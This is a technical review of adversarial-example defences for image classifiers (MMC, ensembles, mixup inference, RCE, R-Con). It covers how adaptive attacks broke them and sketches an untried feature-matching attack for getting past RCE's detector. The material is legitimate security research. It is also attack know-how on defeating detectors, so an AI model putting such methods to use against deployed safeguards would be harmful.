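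They also write, incorrectly, that the original evaluation contains no analysis of adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues describe several adapted losses, and one of them, for a chosen target class, is the same squared distance to a centre, apart from a factor of ½. According to the instructions for the released code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, anyone who wants to run the adaptive attack has to replace the cross-entropy loss by hand in a separate attack library, which could explain the misunderstanding.

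One reason the original adaptive tests left so much accuracy is that the loss for reaching any wrong class only rewards distance from the true centre. For example, if two classes have centres at −10 and 10 on a line, the attack can move an image of the second class from 10.1 to 11 and then 12, increasing its distance from 10 without ever changing the label. The loss for a chosen class does move the image towards that class's centre, but accuracy was still 26.6% after 50 steps. If the tests tried only one target per image, as the description suggests, an attacker who tries all nine wrong classes gets eight more chances.

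The two evaluations therefore went wrong in different ways. The attack on the ensemble used a suitable loss, but its steps were too few and too small. Using more and larger steps cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 10%. More steps would have done little for MMC. The authors ran up to 200 and saw that accuracy had settled after 50, but accuracy can settle even when the attack hasn't found the adversarial examples.

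In both papers, the range of attacks made the defence look better tested than it was. The ensemble paper lists BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum, which are so similar that if one fails, the others are likely to fail too. In the MMC paper, SPSA computed the gradient differently from PGD but used the same loss, so it could not expose a fault in that loss.

A third defence from Pang's group, mixup inference, was also among the 13. It blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs. The group had reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

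### What carries over to RCE

None of these attacks tested RCE. The shared authorship is weak evidence against it, since all 13 defences in the study failed to live up to their claims, whoever had proposed them. Pang's slides for a talk, *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, list the ensemble and MMC as ways to classify adversarial examples correctly and RCE as a way to detect them, so an attack on RCE must also get past a detector.

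The ensemble paper includes a detector that scores inputs by the diversity of the members' predictions. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack this detector, so its resistance to white-box attacks is as uncertain as RCE's resistance to stronger attacks.

The MMC result is still relevant to RCE because Pang and colleagues expected an orderly hidden space to make attacks harder in pixel space. MMC imposes more order than RCE, with centres at a known distance from each other, yet changes within 8/255 still moved almost every image across a boundary. K-density might have caught some of those images, however, because an image gets the wrong label once it passes the halfway point between two centres, even if it is still far from the second one. The published accuracies do not show how close the images came to the second centre.

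The MMC case also weakens one piece of evidence for RCE. On CIFAR-10, white-box attacks on RCE did better than transferred ones, so a common sign of gradient masking was absent. The original white-box attack on MMC also did better than the gradient-free SPSA attack, yet MMC had almost no robustness.

In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a generative classifier with a detector for unusual class probabilities. They picked a normal image of another class and altered the input until its internal features matched that image's. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded every time with perturbations of at most 8/255. They recommend such "feature adversaries" against detectors because any score computed from the features will also match the normal image's.

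Against RCE, the attacker could choose a normal image x_t of the target class with a high K-density and minimise

‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖²

The label and the K-density both depend only on h, so a close enough match in h satisfies both conditions. The attack doesn't have to balance separate label and density terms, and it avoids underflow because it never computes the density during the search. Nobody seems to have tried it on an RCE network. Its success would depend on how much it has to change the pixels, and the published average distortion to improve on is 3.89 on CIFAR-10.

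### Replies, and a return to rejection

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences before publishing. They received replies for 12 of the papers, all confirming that the attacks worked. The study does not identify the paper that got no reply, but the mixup inference team corresponded with the attackers and advised them which version to test.

The group later returned to rejection, this time on top of adversarial training. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (presented at CVPR 2022), Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aim to reject any image the network misclassifies, whether or not someone has altered it, rather than every adversarial image, because an adversarially trained network classifies many adversarial images correctly.

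Their ideal score is the probability of the true class. Suppose a network's confidence in its prediction is above 50%. If the prediction is right, the true class has that same probability. If it is wrong, the true class has less than 50%. The two cases never overlap, but a deployed system does not know the true class. The authors therefore train a small second output, A(x), to estimate the ratio between the probability of the true class and that of the predicted class. The score is

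R-Con = confidence × A(x)

They prove that if A(x) is within ξ/2 of the correct ratio and the confidence exceeds 1/(2−ξ), then R-Con is above 0.5 for every correct prediction and below 0.5 for every wrong one. For example, with ξ = 0.2 and a confidence of 80%, a correct prediction has a ratio of 1, so A is at least 0.9 and R-Con is at least 0.72. If the prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 20%, so the ratio is at most 0.25, A is at most 0.35 and R-Con is at most 0.28.

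Like RCE's Theorem 1, the guarantee depends on a condition that an attacker can try to break, in this case the accuracy of A on the altered image. The authors acknowledge that only some inputs benefit from it, about half of the adversarial ones in one experiment.

In the main tests they use R-Con alone as the score. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of the correctly classified images, three scores on adversarially trained networks compare as follows:

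| Score | Accuracy on accepted images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| K-density | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| Confidence | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| R-Con | 58.2% | 77.6% |

The AUC here measures how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, so K-density's 58.8% does not contradict its much higher figures with RCE, where the task was to separate normal images from adversarial ones. The low figure does suggest that K-density would add little to an adversarially trained classifier. RCE is not among the baselines. R-Con leads plain confidence by less than one percentage point on both measures.

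In the first of two kinds of adaptive test, Pang and colleagues attacked the classifier and the rejection score together, with perturbations of up to 8/255, five combined losses, 500 steps and ten restarts. They report that their method still did better than the baselines. The losses were weighted sums, a design that Bryniarski and colleagues found wasteful. However, Pang and colleagues tried several weights, and one version of the attack targeted multiple classes.

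The second test looks for the smallest change that fools both parts. It uses the C&W attack with an added term for R-Con, and counts a success only if the score exceeds the median for the training set. These are the average L2 distances on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Classifier only | Classifier and rejection |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 0.84 | 2.70 |
| Energy-based detection | 0.85 | 2.42 |
| R-Con | 0.87 | 3.28 |

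Pang's group had used the same unusually strict threshold, the median, for RCE, so the results can be roughly compared. If these distances are on the usual 0–1 scale, fooling the adversarially trained classifier alone took a change of 0.87, about the same as the 0.85 needed to fool both the RCE classifier and its K-density detector. However, the networks and searches differ, and both numbers are only upper bounds on the smallest change that would work.
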